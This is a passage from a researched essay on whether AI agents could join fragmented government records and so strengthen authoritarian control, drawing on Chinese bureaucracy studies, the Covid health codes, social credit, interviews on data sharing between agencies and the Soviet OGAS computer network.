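# Could AI end the bureaucratic fragmentation that has limited state control?

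## What is the claim, and what does bureaucratic fragmentation mean?

Bureaucratic fragmentation is the division of a state's authority, records and knowledge among agencies that do not readily share them. Every large state has some. It can limit an authoritarian government's control even when no court or election can, because the government may be unable to find out what its own agencies know. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether AI could remove that limit by reading and combining the agencies' records.

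Suppose an official in a capital wants every record the state holds on one woman, who grew up in a village, moved to a city at nineteen and has changed jobs twice since. Eight agencies hold records on her, each in its own system: the police, a personnel office, the tax bureau, the social insurance fund, the health bureau, the education bureau, the courts and the border service. The health bureau files her under an insurance number, and the education bureau under a student number that lapsed when she left school. The courts have only her year of birth and her name, which a clerk misspelled. The official sends a request to each agency. Five answer within the month, one of them with a scanned page. Another asks on whose authority the official is making the request, and two never reply.

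The woman is imaginary, but the separate hierarchies are real. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) sorts China's main national organisations into six clusters. The offices that run the personal dossiers belong to one cluster, while the police, courts, prisons and intelligence services belong to another, which has sharp internal tensions.

### Three layers of fragmentation

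Part of the official's trouble lies in the records and their formats. To combine two databases, somebody has to work out which fields mean the same thing, a task called schema matching. One agency's "residence" might be the address where a person lives, for example, while another's is the village where she is registered. Somebody also has to work out which entries concern the same person. This is called record linkage, and it is hard when the only information the entries share is a misspelled name. Until somebody does this work, each agency's records remain a data silo, which other agencies cannot use.

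Organisations and their incentives are another layer of fragmentation. The tax bureau might be able to export its file in an afternoon but still prefer not to, because sharing exposes its mistakes, gives away something of value and earns it nothing. In a chapter of Lieberthal and Lampton's volume, Barry Naughton identified two key resources that Chinese agencies and localities bring to their bargaining over big investment projects: control over material resources, chiefly money, and control over information and skills.

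Law and secrecy can also stop agencies from sharing information. A statute may forbid the health bureau to release a diagnosis, or a classification rule may keep the police register from anyone without clearance. Rulers sometimes create these barriers on purpose, because divided security services find it harder to mount a coup.

Outsiders can't easily tell these layers apart. An agency that doesn't want to share data can say its system is incompatible, and often that will be true. If software could read every format, outsiders could at least see which agencies had been refusing to share.

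### Fragmented authoritarianism

Much of the academic work on this problem comes from the study of China. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described fragmented authoritarianism in *Policy Making in China* (1988), and the political scientist Brødsgaard credits them with the name. In this model, authority is fragmented below the very top of the system. China's agencies have formal ranks as well as separate functions, and a large project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others, so each has something close to a veto. They proceed by bargaining, which Lieberthal and Lampton define as negotiation over resources among units that can effectively block one another.

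In Chinese, the crossing lines of command are called *tiao* and *kuai*. The *tiao* run vertically from a ministry in Beijing down to its local bureaus, and the *kuai* run horizontally from a local government to the departments on its territory. A city's environmental protection bureau, for example, takes policy from the environment ministry and works under the city government. Most local offices are in the same position. A bureau may therefore have two superiors who want different things from it, and a record that satisfies the ministry's form may be of no use to the mayor.

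According to Lieberthal and Lampton, the reforms that began in the late 1970s made the fragmentation worse, partly by accident. Localities acquired money outside the central budget, which let them heed Beijing less. Leaders became less quick to punish officials for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder. The leadership also asked for serious feasibility studies, and agencies responded by gathering information to support the projects they already favoured. This last change directly affects records, because rival agencies collecting facts to win an argument will collect different ones.

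The model may not fit the woman's file well, because its evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, where foreign scholars could get interviews. Lieberthal and Lampton knew of no scholar with enough access to the civilian security agencies to give much insight into them. When their contributors looked at personnel, education and the military, they found much less bargaining. The editors thought this was because bargaining needs tangible resources at stake and policies loose enough to leave room for a deal. Agencies therefore may not fight over a police record as they do over a dam budget, though they may guard it just as closely for different reasons.

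Fragmentation also leaves room for people outside the state to influence policy. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept the 1988 framework but added journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials with a marginal role in a policy, who had learned to use the divisions between agencies. One of his cases is a dispute over a hydropower project at Dujiangyan, the site of a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. The Cultural Relics Bureau had no standing while the issue was the economic development of western China, but it could legitimately take part once opponents had recast the issue as the protection of cultural heritage. If the centre could see and override every agency, such openings would presumably shrink too.

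Scholars dispute whether the model still fits China under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader since 2012. Perry, in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, describes Xi's aim as "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined party gives its leader full loyalty. Tsai (2026), in *Reshaping the State*, writes of "institutional centralisation" and points to the 2018 reform, which created party bodies that took over the work of formerly separate party and government departments. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* goes further and treats the old bargaining order as fundamentally transformed. But Perry reports that the political scientist Dali Yang, who had dropped the model twenty years earlier, took it up again after studying the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan. The two sides may be partly talking about different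 layers, because merging departments changes who gives the orders but can leave two incompatible databases unchanged.

### Legibility and two kinds of power

James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, used the word legibility for how far a state can see and count its people in standard categories. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) summarises the idea by saying that governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they set up registries of births and deaths and require financial reports. By this standard, the woman in the example is legible eight times over. The tax bureau can put her in an income bracket and the education bureau can put her in a graduating class, but the official in the capital can't do either because he or she has neither list.

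The sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 distinction between despotic and infrastructural power helps identify the kind of power at stake. Despotic power is a ruling elite's ability to make decisions without the consent of groups outside it. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. A state can have much of one and little of the other. An ancient emperor could order any subject's death but knew only roughly how many subjects he had. A modern democracy may need months of parliamentary debate to pass a tax, but it then collects that tax from nearly everyone.

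The China that Lieberthal and Lampton described was strong in the despotic sense. They observed that hardly anyone seriously questioned the top leaders' right to make whatever decisions they saw fit. But those leaders depended on the bureaucracy to inform them and to carry out their decisions. AI is relevant to this dependence because even a dictator who is already free of parliamentary checks might well need software to find out what his own tax bureau knows.

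### How an AI agent differs from earlier software

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools to do things like query databases and write code. Today's agents run on large language models, statistical models trained on huge amounts of text. That training lets agents take instructions in ordinary language and work with documents that nobody has prepared for them.

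An agent with permission to read the eight databases would first list the tables and look at the column headings and a sample of the rows. It might infer that "date of birth" in one system and "DOB_2" in another hold the same information, write a short program to convert them, check how many entries now agree, and revise the program where they don't. It would then search for the woman using her name, birth date, home village and employer together.

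Older government software could also do the searching, once people had done the preparatory work. The agencies had to agree on a common identifier, the meaning of each field and a format for exchange. Connecting eight systems takes 28 links if each pair is linked separately (n(n−1)/2 for n systems). A common standard cuts that to eight, one per system, but all eight agencies have to accept the standard and keep to it. Reaching that agreement takes the kind of bargaining that the fragmented authoritarianism model describes.

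The branches of the American military, by comparison, use different words for the same things, and the Department of Defense runs a Terminology Program to get them to adopt common definitions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that language models are extraordinarily well suited to this problem, because they can translate among the jargons while each branch keeps its own. But they warn that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches work, and a smooth translation can hide these until something goes wrong.

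### The argument in six links

Farrell and Shalizi also write that large organisations "do not know what they know". The importance of papers in a Nebraska field office may become clear only when someone reads them alongside statistics gathered in Florida and national data held near Washington. The two think that once all these records are machine-readable, systems built on language models can do a remarkable amount to connect them. But their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy equipped with AI will be harder to control than its critics fear or its promoters hope.

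Bullock and colleagues come closer to the bold version. They imagine AI agents in different institutions sharing information and bargaining on those institutions' behalf, and they warn that control could pass to very few people. But they are writing about artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive work. Joining eight databases requires much less than that. Farrell and Shalizi object to their picture because many of a bureaucracy's difficulties come from conflicts between goals, which no amount of processing will settle. The two papers therefore differ over how much of the problem is a shortage of information.

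Chinese leaders have tried a similar remedy using people. In the 1980s Zhao Ziyang, then premier, set up research institutes that reported to the top leadership. Nina Halpern, another contributor to Lieberthal and Lampton's volume, found that they made leaders less dependent on the ministries for vital information. The hope is that AI agents would also reduce this dependence, but an agent could go through the ministries' own files for every person in them.

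Stated in full, the argument that AI could end fragmentation as a limit on authoritarian control has six links:

1. Fragmentation limits how much control authoritarian states have.
2. Much of that fragmentation lies in incompatible records.
3. AI can reconcile such records cheaply.
4. Those who hold the records will open them, and rulers will want them joined.
5. The joined records are accurate enough to rely on.
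6. The centre can act on what it learns.

Each could fail in the woman's case. The central government may never have needed her file, because a village policeman knew her and did what it wanted. The eight systems may already have been compatible, and the agencies unwilling to share their records. The agent may confuse her with a cousin of the same name. The police may refuse to share their register, or the ruler may not want any single office to hold the whole file. The personnel office may have recorded her as a contented worker because its chief had promised that workers would be contented. Or the file may be complete and correct, but reach an official who has no staff in her city to act on it.

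A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The figure is only illustrative, and the links are surely not independent, since a bureau chief frightened enough to open his records may be frightened enough to falsify them first. A link can also hold partially. If six agencies out of eight complied, the official would know more than before but not everything. A failure at any one link therefore weakens the conclusion but does not necessarily destroy it. It also would not prove that fragmentation is permanent, since a ruler can attack fragmentation with purges and party commissions, as Xi has done, and neither requires compatible databases.

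## How much has fragmentation held back authoritarian states?

If fragmentation limits authoritarian control, the effect should be visible where leaders clearly wanted an integrated system and had the authority to demand one. China has had three such cases since 2014: the Covid health codes, the camera networks and the social credit system. In each case, the leadership got less than it asked for. It is harder to say how much the shortfall held it back, and the answer differs by case.

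### The health codes

In February 2020 Chinese cities began giving residents a coloured code on their phones. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant seven days of isolation and red fourteen days of quarantine. Yu (2022), in *Living in the era of codes*, traces one version to a tool the technology company Alibaba had built to manage its own returning staff. A district of Hangzhou asked Alibaba on 4 February for a system to manage locked-down housing compounds, and the city's code was running a week later. According to *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*, every provincial region on the mainland had adopted health codes within 39 days of the first launch.

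But the regions used separate codes. Yu counts 33 local systems, and people who travelled between regions had to register with a new app each time, a nuisance they called "one person, multiple codes". Transport, immigration and aviation authorities issued codes as well. *Comparative analysis of China's Health Code* points out that the platforms judged risk differently, so a person could be "at risk" on one and free to move on another.

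The State Council, China's cabinet, launched a national health code on 29 February 2020, and the central government later ordered the regions to connect their own codes to it by February 2021. According to the National Health Commission's *China's health authorities urge universal health code recognition* (2020), three health agencies issued a circular in December 2020 telling regional authorities to accept one another's codes. Some regions were slow to comply, and Yu describes travellers whose green codes turned yellow on arrival, which meant a week's quarantine there and another on their return. In January 2022, Teng (2022) reported that people still often needed several local apps plus a national one.

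In September 2022 a senior health official, Mao Qunan, announced that regions now shared the colour of each person's health code nationwide. Even then, according to Bangkok Post's *China to enforce nationwide health code system after public complaints*, a test taken in one province sometimes failed to appear in another province's app, and a vaccination record appeared only if someone entered it by hand in the destination's database. But Yu's interviewees thought the trouble had mostly faded by mid-2021. The two accounts may both be right, because Yu found that regions exchanged only basic information, which seems to have included the colour but not the records behind it.

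An AI agent could have copied those vaccination records. It may not have been able to speed up the sharing of health-code colours, which were already simple records, with three possible values linked to a national identity number. China had also finished a national platform for sharing government data by the end of 2017. *Application of Big Data Technology for COVID-19 Prevention and Control in China* attributes the continuing gaps partly to poor infrastructure and a lack of expertise, and partly to unwillingness to share. A province that accepted another's green code also bore the risk that the code was wrong, at a time when Beijing was punishing local officials for outbreaks.

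Yu opens with a story that circulated on the messaging app WeChat in August 2021. Storms forced a flight from Xining to Lhasa to land in Chengdu, then a high-risk area, and the passengers feared that their health codes would change and keep them out of Tibet. The captain advised them to leave their phones off. They did, and after a half-hour wait they flew on to Lhasa, where their codes were still green. The story may be embellished. If it is true, the airline knew where its passengers had been, but the health code system did not have the airline's records.

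None of this stopped the state from locking down Shanghai for months. Officials lacked precision, but they could make up for it with force. In June 2022 a health official criticised four cities in Hebei province for imposing blanket controls on people arriving from places such as Shanghai and Beijing. Caution probably explains some of that, but a city that can't check new arrivals' records also has a reason to quarantine all of them. In this case fragmentation may have made control cruder without making it much weaker.

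### The red codes in Henan

A few officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, showed what a working system could do. In April 2022 four rural banks in the province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings, and in June depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou to protest. Several told Luo (2022) that their codes were green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. A red code was supposed to mean that the holder was infected or had been close to someone who was.

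Zhengzhou's discipline authorities later found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of whom were already in the city, as Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reported. The others had scanned the city's code from elsewhere, so a red code could stop them before they set out. Two officials had made the decision. One was a deputy head of the party committee that oversees the city's police and courts. The other ran the city's Youth League, according to Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. They told three others to carry it out, including the head of the office for "stability maintenance" and an employee of the city's Big Data Bureau.

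It therefore took five people and a list of the banks' customers, and the authorities never explained how the five had obtained the list. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives on her household registration had turned red along with hers. Another, in Qingdao, said that her Qingdao code turned red a week after her Zhengzhou code did, although she had not left home. If the two events were connected, a false record from Zhengzhou reached another province at a time when genuine test results often did not.

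The case weakens the view that fragmentation protects people from the state. Fragmentation left gaps in the national system for two and a half years, but it didn't protect the depositors, because stopping one protest required only a list of names and control of one city's code. The case also weakens the idea that joining records strengthens the central government, since city officials used the joined system and Beijing had to disown them. A health official, Lei Zhenglong, told a State Council (2022) press conference on 24 June that localities must never change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. Two weeks later depositors' codes were turning red again, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* could not establish why.

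### Thousands of agencies buying cameras

The leadership's plans for video surveillance were at least as ambitious. In 2015 nine party and government bodies called for networked cameras across the country's key public spaces, a programme known as Sharp Eyes. In their policy document, they complained of "unstandardized networking and sharing" and set a target of linking all the cameras in key public areas.

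ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined what officials then bought, using some 76,000 notices about surveillance purchases that central and local offices posted on a government procurement website between 2004 and May 2020. Some notices included long annexes in which officials explained what they wanted and why. Contracts that mentioned Sharp Eyes between 2016 and 2020 totaled more than 14 billion renminbi, or about $2.1 billion. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment.

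Chinese state and party agencies mostly bought surveillance technology separately. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 agencies among the buyers in roughly 22,000 contract awards, an average of fewer than three contracts each. No single database held the country's surveillance data, and even a sophisticated tracking system "may go blind" when its target crosses a county line. The police ministry and its branches alone had at least six databases, including one for fugitives and another for migrants. Access was also uneven. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese surveillance, explains in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) that only the police can use Skynet, an older camera network run by their ministry. Local party committees run Sharp Eyes, but the police have full access to it as well.

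Procurement notices show what officials ordered, which may be more than they got working, and ChinaFile could not send reporters to check. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, which had documented purchases for a police data-sharing project, told ChinaFile that her organisation knew much less about whether the integration had happened. The evidence is also six years old. Contracts for shared video platforms had increased every year up to 2019, and officials in Beijing were seeking a platform that could take in 200,000 cameras and later a million. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned ChinaFile's readers against mistaking a slow, incremental project for chaos. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 100,000 bidding documents and concluded that the state's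 ambitions for collecting personal data were larger than anyone had known. The gap at the county line may well have narrowed since 2020.

Fragmentation may not have made much difference to the state's ability to find the people it most wanted. Jessica Batke, who co-wrote ChinaFile's report, told the South China Morning Post for *In China, is Big Brother everywhere?* that the authorities did not need a perfectly linked national system to track individuals down. The civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong went into hiding and stopped using a mobile phone, though he still went out to eat and exercise. The authorities caught him in February 2020 after nearly two months, a long time for a well-known dissident to avoid capture in a country full of cameras. Outsiders don't know whether cameras helped the authorities find him.

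### Why social credit never became one system

MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* describes a scheme to compile files on whether people, and above all companies, obeyed the law. Agencies were to share these files, so that an offender caught by one would face penalties from many. Brussee, in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, calls the result "fragmented, localized, and mostly targeted at businesses". Chinese leaders had not planned the single score for every citizen that foreign reporting often described, so its absence is no evidence that fragmentation defeated the plan. The agencies' failure to share files is better evidence that it did.

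That failure was large. MERICS, a German research institute, reports that only 10 to 25 per cent of the records on various blacklists kept by sectoral regulators effectively reached the central social credit databases. Even the best-standardised databases were less than 90 per cent complete. One foreign company's record showed a serious offence on one platform but nothing on another.

These records stayed separate even though the state had largely solved the problem of matching them. Every citizen already had an identity number, and the government had given nearly every company and organisation a standard number too, so agencies could tell that two files concerned the same firm without sophisticated software. But the agencies had not agreed on what "credit" meant. Some 47 institutions were involved in the system, and their aims partly conflicted. Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an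 'Everything Bucket'* (2019) describes divisions between the two main regulators, the central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

As a result, local rules diverged. The city of Ningbo could blacklist a firm for interrupting a central source of drinking water, an offence that MERICS did not find in other localities' documents. An AI agent could spot the difference between Ningbo's blacklist and Shanghai's in seconds, but it could not settle whether a firm blacklisted in Ningbo should lose contracts in Shanghai, because that is a policy decision nobody had made.

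Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Shazeda Ahmed* (2020), a profile of a researcher who studied China's social credit system, describes the system as an initiative to build databases and procedures for sharing information. The people building them were often unsure what they were for. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, when researchers asked local officials what social credit was, the officials asked whether the researchers could tell them. In late 2022 the planning agency published a draft law that read as if it had been pasted together from suggestions by every part of the government. Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese law, called it a "Franken-law". NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. In March 2026 the State Council's General Office released its *Implementation Plan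 for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), another attempt to unify how companies are assessed.

One part of social credit has worked throughout. The Supreme People's Court keeps a blacklist of about nine million people who have disobeyed court orders, and those on it can lose the right to fly or take high-speed trains. The China Story attributes the blacklist's success to its being run by a single institution with a clear remit. This is good evidence that fragmentation held back the other parts of social credit, though a list of people who disobeyed a court is also much easier to define than a list of the untrustworthy.

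China's social credit system probably makes the state look more hampered by fragmentation than it is. MERICS calls it the least digitised of China's monitoring schemes and says the more invasive security platforms advanced rapidly and with far fewer limitations. Leaders who tolerate disorder in company ratings might not tolerate it in the monitoring of dissidents.

### What the regime gains from fragmentation

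Fragmentation can also help authoritarian states adapt. Hangzhou had a working health code within days because one district could approach one company without waiting for a national standard, and other places could then copy it. Social credit was similarly easy to redirect. MERICS describes officials using it against people who evaded quarantine, then relaxing it for debtors whose income had collapsed. Perry notes that some scholars attribute the resilience of Communist rule partly to this sort of local flexibility.

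Local discretion also gives Beijing somebody to blame. At the press conference where Lei condemned the misuse of health codes, he named cities and provinces that had gone too far. In two Liaoning cities, railway stations had made passengers with valid negative tests pay 19 yuan for another one. The central policy of stamping out every outbreak stayed in place. Beijing also pushed responsibility for funding onto local governments. The Diplomat's *China's 'Fragmented Authoritarianism' During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that a central agency told them in May 2022 to pay for mass testing themselves. The city of Langzhong could not afford it and announced that residents would pay. The article argues that such bargaining acts as a buffer that helps stabilise the regime.

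A government that could read every city's records as they changed would lose some of that buffer. It could still claim not to have known about the red codes, but fewer people would believe it, and its own officials would know it could have checked. But blaming local officials already causes problems. Those who expect punishment for an outbreak have good reason to overdo the controls, and Beijing then has to rein them in.

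### Has Xi Jinping already ended it?

If Xi's centralisation has already ended fragmentation, AI has little left to remove. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, whose book Perry reviews, believe that Xi has concentrated power to a degree unseen since Mao. They also think this has harmed the system, because officials who once tried out policies now make perfunctory shows of loyalty. Xi's biographer Alfred Chan agrees that authority has moved to Xi and the party, but still finds the system far from monolithic. Lower levels continue to evade central policies, and Xi has often complained about officials who disobey orders.

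*The big data bureau*, Lin and Wang's chapter in Tsai's *Reshaping the State*, uses Brødsgaard's phrase "integrated fragmentation" for a middle position, in which separate departments remain but the leadership gets them to coordinate. Their example is the big data bureau, an office that collects the records of a city's departments on one platform. By October 2018, 79 of China's larger cities had one. Departments have to upload their data, and they need approval from the city's leaders to get data from the platform. Before such bureaus existed, the environmental protection bureau might fine a company while the market regulator rated it excellent. Lin and Wang conclude that the bureaus have solved the problem of data silos "to a certain extent".

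Their evidence comes from interviews with 14 officials in four cities in 2020 and 2021. All 14 worked for the bureaus or for local planning commissions, so they had some reason to report success. Even so, the account fits what happened with the health codes. Hangzhou's code combined police, health, transport and immigration data within the city, and the problems began between regions. The bureaus joined records along the *kuai*, under the mayor. Provincial bureaus collected no data themselves and relied on what the cities supplied. Cities therefore linked their data before Beijing did, and Zhengzhou's officials used their city's system on the depositors.

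By September 2022, Xi's authority over decisions was hardly in doubt. The Diplomat describes local governments locking down over a few cases during the pandemic under his "personal guidance and deployment". Yet that month, in a campaign that mattered to him as much as any, someone still had to type in some travellers' vaccination records to transfer them from one province to another.

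## Why do government agencies keep their records apart?

Two provinces that can't exchange a vaccination record may have bought incompatible software, or one of them may not want outsiders in its database. An AI agent could work around the software, but it would still need permission to use the database. Whether AI could end the fragmentation therefore depends partly on how much of it is technical and how much the agencies have chosen. Researchers at Wuhan University have asked several dozen Chinese officials versions of this question.

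### Interviews in three Chinese cities

*Understanding interagency relationships in the sharing of government data*, by Zhou, Hu and Xu, brings together three studies their group carried out between 2018 and 2021. Each study examined one city government, identified only by a letter.

In late 2018 researchers interviewed 18 leaders, civil servants and IT specialists in City X, one of China's largest cities, with close to ten million people. They found 19 barriers to sharing data and sorted them into four groups: the external environment, partnership between agencies, the readiness of each organisation and the motivation of individuals. Officials said agencies competed for status and for rewards from above, and that data was among their most valuable assets. Sharing was easier between friends and former colleagues, and easier still when the heads of two agencies got on well. Since personal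 ties don't remove technical obstacles such as incompatible file formats, some of this data could presumably have been shared all along.

City Y is much smaller, with about a million people. The researchers interviewed 23 officials from 18 bureaus there between February 2020 and January 2021. This study was about "data stickiness", the added difficulty of getting a piece of data to a particular agency in a form it can use. It found five causes:

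- how willing the holder is to share (data sharing willingness)
- how able the holder is to share (data sharing ability)
- how easily the data can be put into terms outsiders understand (data articulatability)
- where the data sit (data residence)
- how well the agency that wants the data can make use of them (data absorptive capacity)

The study's full report, *"Data stickiness" in interagency government data sharing* (Zhou, Chen and Han, 2021), divides these five into 27 narrower causes. It concludes that the main ones are tension between agencies and the agencies' own lack of preparation. An AI agent might help a small bureau with no data staff understand another bureau's tables, which would ease the problems of preparation and absorption but do much less to reduce the tension between agencies.

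In City Z, which has five million people, the researchers interviewed ten leaders, officials and data workers between June and November 2021 to learn how the behaviour of individual staff affects data sharing. They found four kinds of territorial behaviour. In "identity-oriented marking", staff label data as their own, for instance by using a format peculiar to their bureau. "Control-oriented marking" means setting conditions for access, such as a long application procedure. "Anticipatory defending" means putting up barriers, such as passwords and closed networks, before anyone has asked for data. "Reactionary defending" is how a bureau responds after someone has asked for data or misused data they were given.

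Three cities are a small sample, and the number of interviews is inconsistent, with 51 across the three studies but 76 in the abstract of the combined paper. But the group had found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Collective territoriality as a major barrier to interagency government data sharing*, Chen, Lai and Zhou (2020) reviewed 55 Chinese articles and concluded that agencies collectively mark data as their own and defend it.

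### Incompatible formats as a defence

*Territorial barriers in interagency government data sharing*, by Hu, Zhou and Wang, reports on 45 interviews in three city governments in central China. Many of the officials accepted that all data belong to the government but still thought of their own bureau's data as "ours". One called sharing "a survival problem", because an agency that gives away its data may lose its work to another agency.

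Hu and colleagues' account of incompatible systems matters most for the argument about AI. Each bureau stored its data in its own system, with its own formats and labels, and the researchers conclude that these differences had become "strong and rigid defence walls" against sharing. To process a single matter, one official needed eight systems, each with its own account and password, and had to keep switching between private networks and network cards.

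Agencies also restricted access to their systems and data. One bureau allowed no outside access to its system and printed out whatever data another bureau needed. A bureau that had to use the system could apply formally, but its staff could only watch while the owner's staff operated it. Agencies generally provided basic data but withheld identity numbers, phone numbers, census information and location records, which they called confidential or private. Some turned down requests in person, saying there was no formal procedure.

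One official recalled another bureau asking for help with a case. The data it wanted were on a public website, but instead of saying so, the official's colleagues suggested that it ask other agencies.

None of this proves that agencies made their systems incompatible on purpose. Zhou and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that each agency hired its own supplier and ordered whatever suited its work. The agencies may simply have found the result convenient. Hu and colleagues also based their interview questions on a theory of territorial behaviour, so they were likely to hear about such behaviour. A closed network that looks territorial to a researcher may exist because a security rule requires it.

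The interviews also show that officials were much more willing to share data within their own ministry's hierarchy (the *tiao*) than with other departments in the same city (the *kuai*). One city office wouldn't give marriage records to any other agency in the city, citing privacy, but it submitted all of them to its superior agency. If this is typical, the national ministries may already hold much of what their local bureaus know, but the centre lacks a connection between one ministry's records and another's.

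Some of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed said that data sharing between departments of the same city had never truly succeeded. Lin and Wang heard a more positive account of the big data bureaus, but mostly from the people who run them, while Hu's Wuhan group interviewed people at the agencies that are supposed to hand over the data.

### What an AI agent could get past

The defences that officials described would not all hold up equally well against an AI agent working for the central government:

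| Defence | Could an AI agent get past it? |
|---|---|
| Formats and labels peculiar to one bureau | Yes, once it has the data |
| Eight logins for one task | Yes, if somebody issues it with eight accounts |
| Replies on paper only | Partly: it can read a printout, but only the records that the bureau chose to print |
| Silence about data that are already public | Yes, by finding the website itself |
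| A closed network | No, somebody has to connect it |
| Permission to look at data but not copy them | No, somebody has to change the terms |
| Valuable fields left out | No, somebody has to order their release |
| Refusal because no procedure exists | No, somebody has to create the procedure |

Hu and colleagues list 19 barriers to sharing data, and only two, separate systems and separate ways of labelling data, are mainly about formats. Incompatible systems may still do more damage than several of the other barriers combined. But one interviewee thought that a government document demanding the data would work much better than a network platform.

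If a bureau's data formats no longer kept outsiders from using its records, it could instead classify more fields as confidential or answer more requests on paper.

But some of the unwillingness may simply be a reaction to the cost. Officials told the Wuhan researchers that the central government provided no dedicated money for sharing, so bureaus had to prepare data for others out of their own stretched budgets. If an AI agent did that work, cheaper software could reduce some of the unwillingness as well as the technical obstacles.

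### The Soviet network that ministries did not want

Overcoming the remaining defences takes an order from someone senior, which can be surprisingly hard to get. The Soviet Union spent much of the 1960s considering a national computer network that would have given planners access to economic data from across the country. Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who designed it, dictated his account of what happened in January 1982, shortly before he died, and Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* reproduces it.

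In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to start work on a computerised system for managing the economy. The project became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Department studying how it worked, and in 1963 he visited at least a hundred factories, mines, farms and other sites.

Glushkov's first draft proposed nearly 100 large computing centres in industrial cities, connected by high-capacity lines, with some 20,000 smaller centres below them in ministries and enterprises. (Elsewhere in the book, Malinovsky gives the figures as about 200 and 10,000.) After an automatic identity check, a user anywhere on the network could have retrieved data stored anywhere else on it. Glushkov also developed mathematical models that would use this data to manage the economy.

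He put the cost at 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans and expected the system to bring in at least 100 billion in that time. He warned Kosygin that it would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

Vadim Starovsky, who ran the Central Statistical Department, was one of the plan's firmest opponents. He argued that Lenin had initiated his department and that it was coping well with its tasks. In late 1964 the government gave the plan to his department to rework. A commission rejected the result, and the job passed to Gosplan, the state planning agency. According to Glushkov, Gosplan's only achievement by 1968 was a decree that let each ministry build its own system. The systems were supposed to merge at the end, but he called the outcome a hodge-podge soup.

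News of ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet, revived the plan at the end of the 1960s. A new commission proposed a state committee with the authority to carry it out. Glushkov won over every member except Garbuzov, the finance minister.

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, took up the proposal on 1 October 1970, according to the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development's *The Soviet InterNyet*. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was away in Baku, and Kosygin, by now prime minister, was at a funeral in Egypt. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm he had visited near Minsk, where a computer switched the lights on and off, and played music when a hen laid an egg. He suggested automating all the country's poultry farms before thinking about a general system.

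The Politburo approved a network of computing centres but dropped the economic models. It also reduced the proposed state committee to a department of an existing one. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, conceded that the Politburo might be making a mistake.

Glushkov learned only later that Garbuzov, the finance minister, had also approached Kosygin, the prime minister, and told him that the party's Central Committee would use the new body to monitor the decisions he and his ministers made. By Glushkov's account, this turned Kosygin against the proposal, although Kosygin had commissioned the original plan. Joined records would have let the party monitor the government's economic managers, and Kosygin had as much reason to dislike that as any bureau chief.

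A less famous episode is more relevant to formats. Glushkov recalls in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that his institute developed a standard management system at a radio plant in Kuntsevo, near Moscow. He then obtained orders requiring 600 systems under construction in nine ministries to follow it. Only the Ministry of Machine Building really did, though one other complied to some extent. At least one of the rest officially gave its systems the Kuntsevo name but adopted the design mainly on paper.

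Glushkov thought the Ministry of Machine Building complied because it had started later than the others. The ministries that had already built their own systems didn't want to give them up, which is a different motive from hoarding data. The Kuntsevo order required them to abandon those systems, whereas an AI agent could translate between the systems and let each ministry keep its own. If such agents had existed in 1970, some of the nine ministries might have had no reason to resist, though Garbuzov still would have.

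Glushkov is a partisan witness. He was bitter about losing and suspected that the CIA had influenced the Central Committee. The plan also faced real technical obstacles. By his own account, Soviet statistical offices still used mechanical calculators from 1939, and nobody in the country was developing computers for economic work. Even Malinovsky, who admired him, concedes that the plan may have been premature.

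The historian Benjamin Peters, who used Soviet and Western archives for his book *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), attributes the Soviet Union's failure to build a nationwide computer network more to institutions than to technology. In a review of the book, Yee (2017) quotes him as writing that the story "has far less to do with the technology itself" than with the country's institutional, political, economic and social networks. Gilbey (2016), also reviewing the book, blames committees, personal conflicts, vested interests and slow bureaucracy. He adds that some local centres and industries did benefit from computer models.

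### China's orders to share

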